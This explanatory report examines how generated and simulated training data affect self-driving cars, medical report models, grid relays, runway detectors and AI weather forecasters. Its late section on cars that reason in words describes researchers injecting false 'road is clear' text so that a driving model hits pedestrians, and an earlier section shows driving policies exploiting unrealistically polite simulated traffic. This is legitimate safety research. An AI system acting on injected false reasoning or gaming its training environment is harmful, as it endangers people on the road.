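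Xiaomi's engineers compared the resulting policy with two others on 1,000 NAVSIM scenes. The policy trained in the generated world collided in 0.4% of them, and the others in 1.2% and 1.4%. It made about as much progress as the better of the other two (84.5% against 84.7%), so it didn't avoid collisions just by driving more slowly. But the comparison with that policy is based on 4 collisions against 12. If the two policies' results are treated as independent, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ninefold.

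The evaluation was also probably not independent of the training. The test scenes were new, but the published examples suggest that the same world model generated the images for both. The trained policy had therefore already been trained on how that model draws cars and how its simulator moves them. The other two policies may have collided more often partly because the images were unlike those they were trained on. Testing all three in a different simulator would help to settle this.

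Xiaomi offers some evidence that its generated world resembles real driving. Its engineers ranked six versions of a policy by how often they changed lanes dangerously or braked late, and the ranking was similar to that from tests with real vehicles, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84. With only six versions, the true correlations could be much weaker, perhaps 0.2 or less. The result may also not carry over to policies trained in the same world, since they could have learned its faults.

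Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Crisp-Drive*, used a more independent test. They trained a driving policy on a world model's predictions of a compact description of the scene, then scored it on Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in the hand-written CARLA simulator. An error that existed only in the world model would not have helped the policy there. It successfully completed 63.2% of the test routes, 10.5 percentage points more than the best other policy trained with a world model. That success rate is still far too low for a public road, and the paper's real-world trial used a slow automated guided vehicle.

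Results from ordinary cars on public roads would be the best evidence. *X-World 1.6* (2026), which presents another driving world model, says that its developers have run such training from start to finish and that their road testers noticed improvements, but it gives no measurements.

### Can polite traffic teach a car to be aggressive?

Even if every generated image is perfect, other road users may behave unrealistically. Suppose a policy earns 0.2 points for pushing into a gap and loses 1 point if it causes a collision. If the other driver gives way with probability p, and otherwise the cars collide, the expected reward is

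0.2p − (1 − p) = 1.2p − 1

Pushing in earns a positive reward on average only if more than 83% of drivers give way. If 99% of simulated drivers give way, it earns about 0.19 points on average, so training encourages it. If only 75% of real drivers do, the same behaviour loses 0.10 points on average and causes a collision in a quarter of attempts.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, warn about this kind of exploitation. Many driving benchmarks control the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and the resulting traffic is predictable and cooperative. Their experiment tested a related problem. They trained a policy by self-play, meaning that it controlled every car in the scene, and then placed it among other kinds of traffic. A drive scored zero if the car caused a collision,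 left the road or failed to reach its goal. The table shows scores out of 100 on 1,000 difficult scenes, along with those of a planner that follows hand-written rules and a model trained to imitate recorded drivers:

| Surrounding traffic | Self-play policy | Rule-based planner | Imitation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.1 | 33.3 |
| Aggressive cars | 58.4 | 34.0 | 34.9 |
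| Intelligent Driver Model | 46.7 | 24.0 | 27.7 |
| Cautious cars | 44.3 | 16.5 | 21.5 |
| Replayed recordings | 38.8 | 20.6 | 37.7 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the self-play policy overfitted to its training traffic, but some traffic is harder to drive in regardless of training. The self-play policy scored 35% lower among replayed recordings than among its own copies, but the rule-based planner, which never trained with any of this traffic, also scored 29% lower when the traffic changed in the same way. With cautious cars, the rule-based planner's score fell by a larger percentage than the self-play policy's. The imitation model supports their conclusion better, because it did best among replayed recordings, the kind of driving it had learned from.

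The self-play policy did almost as well among aggressive cars as among its own copies, but much worse among cautious ones. These results also don't fit the simple explanation that polite traffic produces an aggressive policy. The scores alone don't show whether the policy hit the cautious cars or got stuck behind them.

Traffic that doesn't react can also reward bad driving. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) examined TrafficBots V1.5, a model that generates the movements of all the vehicles in a scene. In one example, they made the self-driving car follow its recorded path and stop at a yellow light. The generated car behind it didn't brake and ran into it. A policy trained in this traffic would learn that stopping at yellow lights causes collisions.

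Such models learn by moving every car at once, so they can avoid conflicts by choosing compatible paths for all of them. They get less practice reacting to a car they don't control. Schofield and colleagues found that when the self-driving car followed its recorded path, 16.7% of scenes became clearly less realistic with TrafficBots and 35.6% with a second model, GUMP, even though GUMP scored better on the usual test of realism. The rate was only 0.6% for a third model, SMART, which learns from recorded movements rather than from its own predictions.

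Schofield and colleagues partly fixed the problem by retraining TrafficBots with a 10% chance that each vehicle would follow its recorded path, so the model had to react to vehicles it didn't control. The rate fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, while the usual realism score barely changed. They didn't train a driving policy with either version, so the effect on driving is still a prediction.

Xiaomi's collision results may have the same problem. In one published test scene, a policy that had not trained in the generated world waited behind a stopped vehicle, and another car hit it from behind. The policy that had trained there drove around the stopped vehicle. If the car behind was following a fixed path, the test penalized waiting, which may be safer on a real road.

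*SimScale* (2025) measured how reactive traffic affects training. Two policies trained on simulated scenes in which other cars reacted scored 44.4 and 46.7 on a difficult version of NAVSIM. They scored 43.7 and 45.6 when trained on scenes in which the other cars didn't react, despite having more of those scenes. Reactive traffic therefore seems to help, but only by about one point out of 100.

Another option is to mix the traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) trains its policy among cars that replay recordings, cars that follow rules and cars that use a learned policy, so a habit that exploits one kind of driver may fail with another. None of these studies trained one policy among drivers who nearly always give way and another among realistic drivers, then counted how often each forced its way in. That experiment would directly measure whether training among drivers who give way makes a policy more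 aggressive.

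## Which other safety-critical systems learn from generated data?

Outside driving, medicine has the clearest evidence that generated data can harm a safety-critical system. In electricity grids and aviation, developers mostly train on simulated data rather than data generated by AI models. AI weather models learn from a record that comes partly from a physical model, but millions of observations correct that record every day. These weather models are in daily use, while nearly all the other evidence comes from laboratory studies.

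### Medical reports and scans

Some hospitals already use AI to write parts of the medical record. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* that 31.5% of US hospitals use generative AI in their clinical work. If developers train new models on those records, the models learn partly from generated text. The researchers simulated an accelerated version of this feedback loop, so their results show only what could happen in hospitals.

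One of their experiments closely resembles the use of machine-made labels in driving. A model learned to write reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. The next model trained on the same X-rays, but with reports that the first model had written, and so on for four generations:

| | First model | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Different words used | 8,186 | 94 |
| Unique reports | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| Pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) detected | 83% | near 0% |
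| False reassurance | 13.3% | 40.3% |

A report gives false reassurance when it mentions no acute problem but the X-ray shows a critical one. Each model copied the omissions in its training reports even though the images were real, as happens with boxes missing from a teacher model's labels.

The exact figures warrant some caution. In one passage, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) falls from 82% to 30%, but in another, the last model reports the condition in 95% of all images. The design was also a worst case, because each generation's reports replaced all the earlier ones.

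He and colleagues tested a milder loop with a model that writes reports without images. When it trained only on generated reports, its perplexity on real text rose from roughly 5.4 to 212. When a quarter of each generation's data was real, perplexity reached only 8.2, and with three quarters it reached 6.2. By this measure, a modest share of real data prevents nearly all the damage. But the reports remained very uniform. The model trained with a quarter real data used only 43 different words, too few to include many names of rare diseases, while the model trained with no real data used 62.

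The researchers raised the vocabulary to 93 words, with the same share of real reports, by keeping the generated reports that were most similar to real ones and favouring unusual real reports over typical ones. Generating five times as many reports did not help. Perplexity was 347, compared with the original 212, but the spread around 212 was almost as large as 212 itself, so this is weak evidence that generating more reports makes the results worse.

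A generator can also lose a rare feature in a single step. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* describes a generator that produced training images for leukaemia classifiers. Its images of donors' bone marrow lacked megakaryocytes, the large cells that produce platelets, possibly because these cells appear rarely in the real images.

To measure the effect on diagnosis, He and colleagues trained one classifier on 5,000 real chest X-rays and another on 5,000 generated ones, then tested both on 500 real images. They scored each classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it. The classifier trained on generated images scored 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for effusions and for fractures. Adding 4,000 generated images to 1,000 real ones brought no consistent improvement. These figures are rough for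 rare diseases, because a condition that affects 2% of patients would appear only about ten times in the test set.

The review *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* is more favourable. It cites studies in which generated images substantially improved disease classifiers, and some in which a large enough set of them helped as much as real images. It also warns that these gains are overstated if the same patient appears in both the training and the test data. *Generating Brain MRI with StyleGAN2-ADA* describes generated scans that deceived expert radiologists but did not cover the full variation of real ones.

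Models can also miss rare findings for reasons other than training on generated data. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) tested several models that write reports on CT scans. The models detected at most 8.8% of the rarest quarter of findings, compared with 19% to 30% of the common ones, because they tended to repeat stock descriptions of a normal scan. A design that separated interpreting the scan from writing the report detected rare and common findings about equally often.

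The main safeguard in a hospital is a doctor who checks the report. He and colleagues had two physicians correct 100 generated discharge summaries. The physicians rewrote about 57% of the text from the first model and 88% of the text from the third and fourth generations. He and colleagues argue that hurried doctors would let fluent but unsafe text through, but their experiment didn't test this, because the physicians had been asked to correct the text. An omission is harder to catch than a false statement, since the doctor has to study the X-ray to notice it. According to *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, models trained on artificial data have largely not been tested in clinical trials that follow patients forward in time.

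### Faults on the electricity grid

When a tree falls on a power line, the current can surge within milliseconds. A protective relay measures the current and voltage to decide whether to trigger a circuit breaker, which disconnects the line. *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Fault Detection* (2026) compares models that make this decision from 10 to 50 milliseconds of measurements, which leaves no time for a person to check it.

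Developers usually train models that detect power-line faults on simulated faults. Simulation has an advantage over generated data because the simulator calculates currents from known equations, and engineers can produce as many examples of a rare fault as they need. According to *Impact of Data Sparsity on Machine Learning for Fault Detection* (2025), three-phase faults, which short-circuit all three conductors of a line, cause the most severe disruptions but make up only 5% of faults. A detector could therefore miss all of them and still detect 95% of faults.

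Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) built *EvEMTBench*, a public benchmark of simulated faults on four power grids. They tested models on faults similar to those in the training data, then on the same grid under different operating conditions. The second test revealed failures that the first had missed. When they moved models to a different grid, performance fell much less for detecting faults than for locating them. A relay that detects a fault but misjudges its position may disconnect a healthy line.

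Simulators may leave out complications found in real grids. *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection* (2026) analyses 12,053 recordings from RTE, the French transmission operator. Routine switching and connecting a transformer can hide a fault or look like one. The recordings also lack exact start times for each event, so developers can't simply use them as a labelled test set.

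Some researchers respond to this shortage of labelled examples by generating faults. *F2GAN* (2025) describes a generator that produces extra fault data to train a classifier for a microgrid, a small local power network. But the study's "real" data came from a real-time simulator. Good results would show that the classifier works on that simulator, but would be little evidence that it works on a physical grid.

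AI models also generate electricity demand for planning studies. The model in *Coherent Load Profile Synthesis with Conditional Diffusion* (2025) produces daily demand curves for substations. With only weather data and a description of the substation as input, it generated curves that looked plausible individually but did not consistently reproduce the behaviour of the whole network. Correlation between substations could explain this. If demand at each of N substations varies with standard deviation σ, and each pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

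σ × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

If demand at each of 100 substations has a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of their total demand is 10σ if the substations are independent, but 71σ if the correlation between each pair is 0.5, for example because a heatwave makes people turn on the air conditioning. A model that generated each substation's demand curve correctly but independently would badly underestimate the peaks that overload a network.

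Giving the model each day's minimum, average and maximum demand improved the extremes, and the generated data then affected the network much as real meter data did. However, a planner who wants to study an unprecedented heatwave must get the maximum from another source, so the model can't be used to estimate how high demand might go.

If a relay on a power grid fails to act, backup relays normally disconnect a larger area automatically after a short delay, which causes a wider outage but limits the damage. A backup relay that used the same model as the first could miss the same fault. The fault studies above used simulated grids and archived recordings, so they offer little evidence of how such models would perform when controlling live circuit breakers.

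### Runway images for aircraft

Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, trained a detector to find runways in pictures from an aircraft's camera. The researchers, from Airbus and the aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO, had 1,000 real training images from 19 airports, all taken by day. They produced another 10,000 with the flight simulator X-Plane, half of them at night. The test used 200 real images by day and 200 by night, from eight other airports:

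| Training images | AP by day | AP by night |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated only | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real and simulated | 66.8 | 43.4 |

Every detector trained for the same number of steps, so extra training can't explain the gain, as it could in many driving studies. However, the detector trained only on real images went through each one about 80 times and may have memorised some of them. It also had no night images. The result therefore shows that simulated night images are much better than none, but not that they are as good as real ones. Even with the simulated images, the detector was far less accurate by night than by day.

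Relying on one simulator is also risky. In *LARD 2.0* (2026), detectors trained on a mixture of simulators and virtual globes performed much better on images from different sources than detectors trained on a single simulator. Detectors trained only on X-Plane were particularly unreliable.

Chigot and colleagues decided against generative models because these need many real images and don't label their output automatically. Driving developers avoid the labelling problem by starting from labelled boxes. The need for real images is harder to avoid in aviation, where collecting them outside normal flying conditions is dangerous and heavily regulated. The study therefore provides direct evidence about simulated data but only indirect evidence about generated data.

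An aircraft can check its runway detector in ways that a car can't check its pedestrian detector. Runways don't move, so Chigot and colleagues could calculate the labels for their real images from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway. As long as GPS works, an aircraft could repeat that calculation in flight and compare the result with the detector's. Pilots also usually have enough time to abort the landing, since an aircraft flying at 140 knots on a typical three-degree descent takes about 16 seconds to reach the ground from a height of 60 metres. But the study tested single images, not landings, so it did not measure how well these safeguards would work.

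### Why weather forecasting is different

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used an AI model called AIFS in its daily operations since February 2025. Like most AI forecasters, AIFS learned mainly from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model with observations. ECMWF trained it on data from 1979 to 2022 and then fine-tuned it on more recent records.

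To estimate the current weather, meteorologists start with a recent forecast and correct it with new observations. ECMWF's *Integrated Forecasting System* calls the result an analysis, and a reanalysis applies the same method to past decades. For a single temperature, the correction is roughly

analysis = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the observation is more reliable than the forecast. Suppose the physical model adds an error of 0.1 °C in every cycle. With no observations, the error would reach 10 °C after 100 cycles. With accurate observations and K = 0.5, each correction halves the accumulated error, which settles at 0.1 °C. In general, an error of b per cycle settles at

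b × (1 − K)/K

If K is 0.1, as it might be where observations are poor, the error settles at 0.9 °C. A generator that trains on its own output has no observations to correct its accumulated errors.

AIFS receives new starting conditions every six hours, based on about 60 million observations, according to *ECMWF's AI forecasts become operational*. Its forecasts therefore start close to the actual weather, even if the previous ones were wrong.

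This makes AIFS dependent on the system that prepares its input. For a 2026 memo, Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues at ECMWF removed whole groups of observations, such as those from weather stations, balloons and aircraft. For most groups, AIFS's errors grew more than the physics-based system's, and in the tropics the percentage increase could be twice as large. AIFS remained more accurate overall.

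The memo also reports that when ECMWF improved the analyses, AIFS initially produced significantly worse forecasts from them, because the new input differed from its training data. Engineers had to fine-tune AIFS on the new analyses. Other trained systems could have the same problem, for example when a carmaker installs a better camera.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Correcting an AI forecaster with observations keeps it close to the current weather, but doesn't guarantee good forecasts of events more extreme than any in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three AI models on such events in 2018 and 2020. The AI models were mostly more accurate on average than ECMWF's physics-based forecast, HRES, but HRES was better for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths.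 The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit.

This is partly because these models are trained to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the average outcome. If there is a 90% chance of 34 °C and a 10% chance of 42 °C, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 34.8 °C. Such forecasts will miss every 40-degree record in these situations, even if the model has estimated the odds perfectly.

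*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that whether HRES or AI models rank higher depends on the score. HRES tended to do best on scores that ignore false alarms and count only records that actually occurred. AI models generally did better on scores that included false alarms, though one of these can penalise a false alarm three times as much as a comparable miss. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while HRES's were mostly false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had also tested HRES in ways that count false alarms, and it still came out ahead, so the choice of score remains disputed.

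The newest evidence favours AI models that produce a range of forecasts instead of one. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the uncertainty. Depending on the forecast length, 39% to 45% of record temperatures in 2022 were higher than every forecast in the physics-based set, compared with 9% to 17% for one AI model and 11% to 21% for the other. Two of the researchers behind the earlier study had expected probabilistic AI models to have similar limitations (Physics World, 2026), but this result suggests otherwise for heat.

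The study covers only heat in one year. A standard statistical correction also reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, although the AI models remained better on most other measures. Together, the studies suggest that forecasting a single average outcome causes much of the AI models' weakness on records, but they don't show that learning from a reanalysis causes it.

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) suggests adding simulated extreme events to the training data, among other remedies. Forecasters also have time to compare several models before they issue a warning, and ECMWF still runs its physics-based system alongside its AI model, AIFS.

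### What makes a field more or less exposed

New observations protect a system best when they reveal its mistakes. Forecasters can check a temperature forecast against the next day's measurement without anyone labeling the data, but a new X-ray or road recording doesn't come with a correct answer to check against.

Developers can detect a system's weakness sooner when the dangerous event is common. Zhang and colleagues counted 162,751 heat records worldwide in 2020. One heatwave accounts for many of these, since each location and time counts separately, but there are still enough to test a forecasting model within a year. A grid operator may wait years for a three-phase fault on a particular line. Simulated data can make up for the lack of real faults fairly well, because the equations for electrical currents are known. It is less reliable when the danger depends on how a pedestrian or another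 driver will react.

The time a person has to intervene ranges from days for a heatwave to milliseconds for a grid fault. A car at 50 km/h reaches a pedestrian 30 metres ahead in about two seconds. A safety driver watching the road might brake in time, but a remote operator who first has to understand the scene probably could not.

When a person has no time to act, safety depends on a second system that doesn't share the first one's faults. If each system misses one danger in 100 and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if a tenth of the first system's misses come from a fault that the second shares, both will miss at least one in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues found that AI forecasters tend to make errors on the same events, possibly because they learned from the same data. A second neural network in a car would add much less protection if it had been trained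 on video from the same generator as the first.

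## How do these failures differ from a chatbot's?

A chatbot's mistake usually does no harm until someone acts on it, whereas a car acts on its own mistakes within a second or two. Training on generated data can cause similar faults in both, including the loss of rare cases, but in a car these faults are harder to notice in advance and harder to undo. The car also has protections that most chatbots lack, such as sensors that measure its surroundings. These differences are smaller for chatbots that can operate other software and for cars that reason in words.

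| | Chatbot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| How generated data enters | AI-written text from the web, or text that developers generate for training | Generated video, machine-made labels, generated traffic and the driving of earlier policies |
| What degradation looks like | Repetitive or false answers, often to ordinary questions | Normal driving until a rare object or situation appears |
| How an error spreads | A reader believes it, repeats it or acts on it | The planner treats an occupied road as empty and the car keeps going |
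| Who can notice | The reader, if they know the subject | A safety driver, if there is one, or a separate safety system |
| How long they have | Often minutes or days | Often about two seconds |
| Whether it can be undone | Usually, until someone acts on it | Not after a collision |

Degradation is easier to see in a chatbot partly because people read its output. When a language model in a model collapse experiment responded to a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits, anyone could see that it had failed. Chatbots can also lose rare cases less visibly, as when a fluent medical report leaves out a collapsed lung, but a doctor can compare the report with the X-ray. Passengers don't read a robotaxi's list of detected objects, so they won't notice if a cyclist is missing.

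When a chatbot only writes text, a person decides whether to act on it. A chatbot that can also delete files, send emails or transfer money may act without that decision, and correcting the chatbot afterwards won't restore a deleted archive that had no backup. However, its developer can often require a person to approve such actions first, which isn't possible when a self-driving car has to brake immediately.

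### The type and duration of an error

At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres in each second that its detector misses a pedestrian. Suppose she is standing 30 metres ahead on a dry road. Full braking takes about 12 metres, so the car can still stop if the detector misses her for a few frames, or even for nearly 1.3 seconds. If it misses her for 1.5 seconds, the car hits her at about 25 km/h. If it misses her for two seconds, the car hits her at about 45 km/h, which could kill her.

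In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) inserted false perceptions into a simulated self-driving car to measure their effect. The car has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approach at up to 54 km/h. Its control software looks for a gap in the traffic and adjusts the car's speed to reach it. The researchers altered the information this software received from perception, so they didn't need to model a particular camera or neural network. They ran 8,695 simulations without inserted errors, which still included some ordinary sensor noise, and 9,661 in which errors could occur.

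Roughly 1% of the runs without inserted errors ended in a collision. Each type of error multiplied the odds of a collision by a different factor:

- **Missing a vehicle:** 5.2
- **Missing everything in a region 40 to 60 degrees wide:** 4.9
- **Rotating the scene by 5 to 25 degrees:** 2.5
- **Seeing a vehicle that doesn't exist:** 2.2
- **Receiving information 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late:** 1.8
- **Misjudging every vehicle's distance by the same percentage:** 1.5, which could be due to chance

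This ranking probably understates the danger of seeing vehicles that don't exist. A run counted as collision-free even if the car waited at the intersection forever. The scenario also had no vehicle behind the car, so needless braking could not cause a rear-end crash.

The danger also depended heavily on the details of the error. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. Hiding the first crossing vehicle or adding a false copy of it raised the odds sixfold, while the same errors involving the third vehicle lowered them by about three-quarters. Rotating the scene 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but rotating it to the left had no clear effect. A detector's average score would not show which of its errors affect the gap the car is about to use.

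To study the effect of an error's duration, Nascimento and colleagues gave each error a probability between 1% and 50%. In half of the test conditions, the software redrew at random every 14.5 milliseconds whether the error was present, so it flickered. In the other half, the software drew once at the start, and the error either lasted for the whole run or never appeared. For any given probability, both methods produce the same amount of error on average. But flickering errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.3 and lasting errors by 3.9, so the same amount of error does more harm when it comes in one long stretch.

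The collision rate for lasting errors also understates their effect, because only about 18% of those runs, averaged over the five probabilities, should have contained an error. If the rest were as safe as the runs without inserted errors, the collision rate in the affected runs was about 15% to 20%.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on another of the study's results. Nascimento and colleagues report that the car's smallest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres without inserted errors and 1.73 metres less in the group with lasting errors. Only 18% of runs in that group contained an error, so if errors alone caused the difference, the distance in those runs would have had to shrink by an average of 9.5 metres, more than the original distance. Something else must have differed between the two sets of simulations. The collision results look sounder, because the odds of a collision were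 close to normal when errors had a probability of 1% or 5%, and rose to 8.5 times normal at 50%.

The exact factors won't carry over to real cars, because the study covers one intersection and a simple controller. It also doesn't show that generated data causes any of these errors. But brief losses of information matter on real roads. In one collision, a Waymo robotaxi was following a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

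### One update, thousands of cars

A person who misreads a closed motorway lane affects one car, but a fleet running the same software can repeat the mistake in every car. *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that three Waymo robotaxis entered the same active construction closure near Burlingame, California. Rivers (2026) writes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's recalls over closed lanes and police hand signals covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

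Shared software concentrates accidents, though it doesn't necessarily cause more of them. Suppose an unusual situation arises 1,000 times a year. If human drivers independently get it wrong 1% of the time, about ten encounters go wrong each year. If instead there is a 1% chance that a fleet's software has a blind spot for this situation, the average is still ten, but most likely nothing goes wrong, and if the blind spot exists, all 1,000 encounters do.

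The fleet has an advantage if its developer quickly recognises the pattern of failures and the fix works. Because there is only a 1% chance of the fleet having the fault, fixing it after 20 failures lowers the average number of failures from ten to 0.2.

Waymo's problem with school buses shows why a fix can't be taken for granted. Some robotaxis stopped for a bus with flashing red lights but moved off again before the lights went out, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the software had the fault from 20 August 2025 until a new release on 5 November, and the cars received 12 citations in less than two months. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator.

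A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had failed. The Straits Times reported that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the cars had the remedy. But the faulty software ran for about 11 weeks, while the corrected software had been in use for roughly a year, so most violations could fall in the later period even if the fix had made them rarer. The number of violations per school bus encountered would be a better measure of whether the fix worked.

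Waymo explained the original fault in terms of the car's priorities, not its training data. The software could classify the car as blocking the bus and needing to move out of the way. But a blind spot caused by generated data would spread the same way, since every car would receive the same trained network.

A single update can also spread a fault to every user of a chatbot. But if the chatbot only gives advice, each user decides separately whether to act on it. Some will doubt or ignore a false answer, which limits the harm. A robotaxi's passengers can't approve its decisions before it acts on them.

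### What protects a car

A self-driving car can check some of its conclusions against physical measurements. If the camera network misses a stopped truck, lidar or radar may still detect it. Waymo also uses detailed maps, which help when visibility is poor. A chatbot can look up facts or run a calculation, but it often has no independent measurement to test a claim against.

The sensors protect the car less if their networks all learned from the same faulty labels. Maps help least with very recent changes, such as a newly closed lane.

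The operator can also limit where the car drives. According to the NTSB, Waymo classes its system as Level 4, meaning it handles all of the driving but only within a restricted area. After a robotaxi entered a flooded lane in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. All affected vehicles had received these changes by the end of that day, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). A chatbot's developer can block certain topics, but users can phrase a question in many ways, so these limits are harder to enforce than geographic ones.

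When the software's confidence is low, a car can usually slow down and stop, but an aircraft in mid-air has no such fallback. Stopping works only if the system detects a problem, and it gets no warning when it misses a pedestrian.

Detecting a hazard isn't always enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down without stopping. More training images of floods might not have helped, because the software had already recognised the hazard.

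Stopping can also cause problems when many cars do it at once. IBTimes UK reports that robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock during power outages in San Francisco in December 2025. Even when stopping is safe for one car, hundreds of cars stopping together may block an ambulance.

### When a car reasons in words

Some cars now contain models similar to those behind chatbots, such as the vision-language models Waymo uses to interpret a police officer's hand signals. Some research systems also write out their reasoning before they choose a path. These systems can therefore describe an object that isn't there, as a chatbot might, and possibly act on it, whereas a world model's hallucination appears in a predicted scene.

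*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems in the CARLA simulator. ORION, a research model, learned to drive in CARLA, while NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo v1.5 learned from data recorded on real roads. Each test scene contained one important feature, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car or a traffic light. Three language models checked the systems' written reasoning, and their majority verdicts agreed almost perfectly with human judgements on 200 samples.

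When a pedestrian was in the car's lane, ORION's descriptions included something that wasn't there in 50% to 72% of cases, depending on the distance, compared with 17% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. At 10 to 20 metres, the real pedestrian appeared in 25% of ORION's descriptions and about 75% of Alpamayo's. ORION's output was also self-contradictory in 14% of 126 examples that the researchers checked by hand, while Alpamayo's almost never was.

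Nguyen and colleagues then compared the speed change stated in the text with the one the system commanded. For ORION, the two were compatible in 74% to 100% of cases. For Alpamayo v1.5, compatibility fell as low as 13% when a stopped car blocked the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead. Part of the mismatch was due to timing, because Alpamayo often braked early and its text still described braking when the car was already barely moving.

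ORION's explanations therefore looked more trustworthy until the researchers replaced the text and measured how the planned path changed. As a control, they first put each model's own text back in, which changed nothing. They then gave ORION a text that made it plan to travel 0.44 metres less over three seconds. Shuffling that text's words into nonsense had almost the same effect (0.43 metres), and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect (0.85 metres). So the text influenced the path, but not through its meaning. ORION's reasoning and driving probably agreed because both responded to the same images.

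Alpamayo v1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text describing a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less than normal in about six seconds. On another empty road, it got stuck in all four attempts while its own text described nonexistent speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced that text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

False text could also override what the cameras showed. The researchers placed an obstacle in the simulated road and repeatedly inserted text saying that the road was clear. Alpamayo v1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three of four, but it stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. Without the false text, it stopped for every obstacle.

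These trials show that written reasoning can cause a collision, but not how often this would happen. The researchers wrote the false text themselves and inserted it throughout the drive. CARLA's images were also unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which may have made it rely more on text than it would on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the measured effects as an upper bound.

Generated training data could make this problem worse. If another model writes the explanations used to train a driving system, the system is also trained on any objects that model invents. In a system like ORION, this might mainly make the explanations less accurate. In one like Alpamayo v1.5, it could make the car brake for an animal that isn't there, and an explanation that leaves out a pedestrian could contribute to the car hitting that person.

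## What tests would show that such a system is safe?

No single test can show that a self-driving system is safe, and no developer can drive every new version of its software far enough to prove that fatal crashes are rare. But developers can test the data generator, the dataset, the trained system and the car in service in turn, so that later tests may catch faults that earlier ones missed. This works only if the evaluators don't share the faults of the system they are checking.

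| Stage | Main test | Evidence that would fail it | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Run the same driving software on real recordings and generated copies | The car brakes in one and not in the other | Scenes that no one has recorded |
| Dataset | Trace clips to their source and have people search the raw recordings | Unlabelled road users, or test drives that also trained the generator | Events missing from the recordings |
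| Trained system | Compare it with one trained equally long without generated data | Worse results for any critical type of road user | Types with too few test examples |
| Car in service | Supervised driving, then a gradual release | More dangerous events than with the previous version | Events too rare to appear, and hazards the car doesn't detect |

### The generator

A generated scene should make driving software behave as it would on a real road. *Beyond the Benchmark* tested a planner on real frames and on simulated versions of them. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop matched on 99.0% of frames. This is good for ordinary driving, but the other 1% could include the frames in which a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Evaluators should therefore report agreement separately for moments when the car needed to brake.

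Waabi's realism score of 99.7% comes from a similar comparison of whole drives. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, explains that the company recreates a real drive in its simulator, lets the same software release drive it again, and compares the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Urtasun, Waabi's founder, argues that matching individual drives is better than comparing overall statistics. A car could brake hard as often in the simulator as on a real motorway, but for non-existent pedestrians in the simulator and scraps of tyre on the motorway. Her post doesn't explain what the distance is relative to. If it is the length of the drive, a score of 99.7% over 500 metres leaves an average gap of 1.5 metres, which could decide whether the car hits a cyclist. The five published examples are all routine manoeuvres, such as taking an exit. An average over such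 drives could stay near 100% even if the simulator left out every crash.

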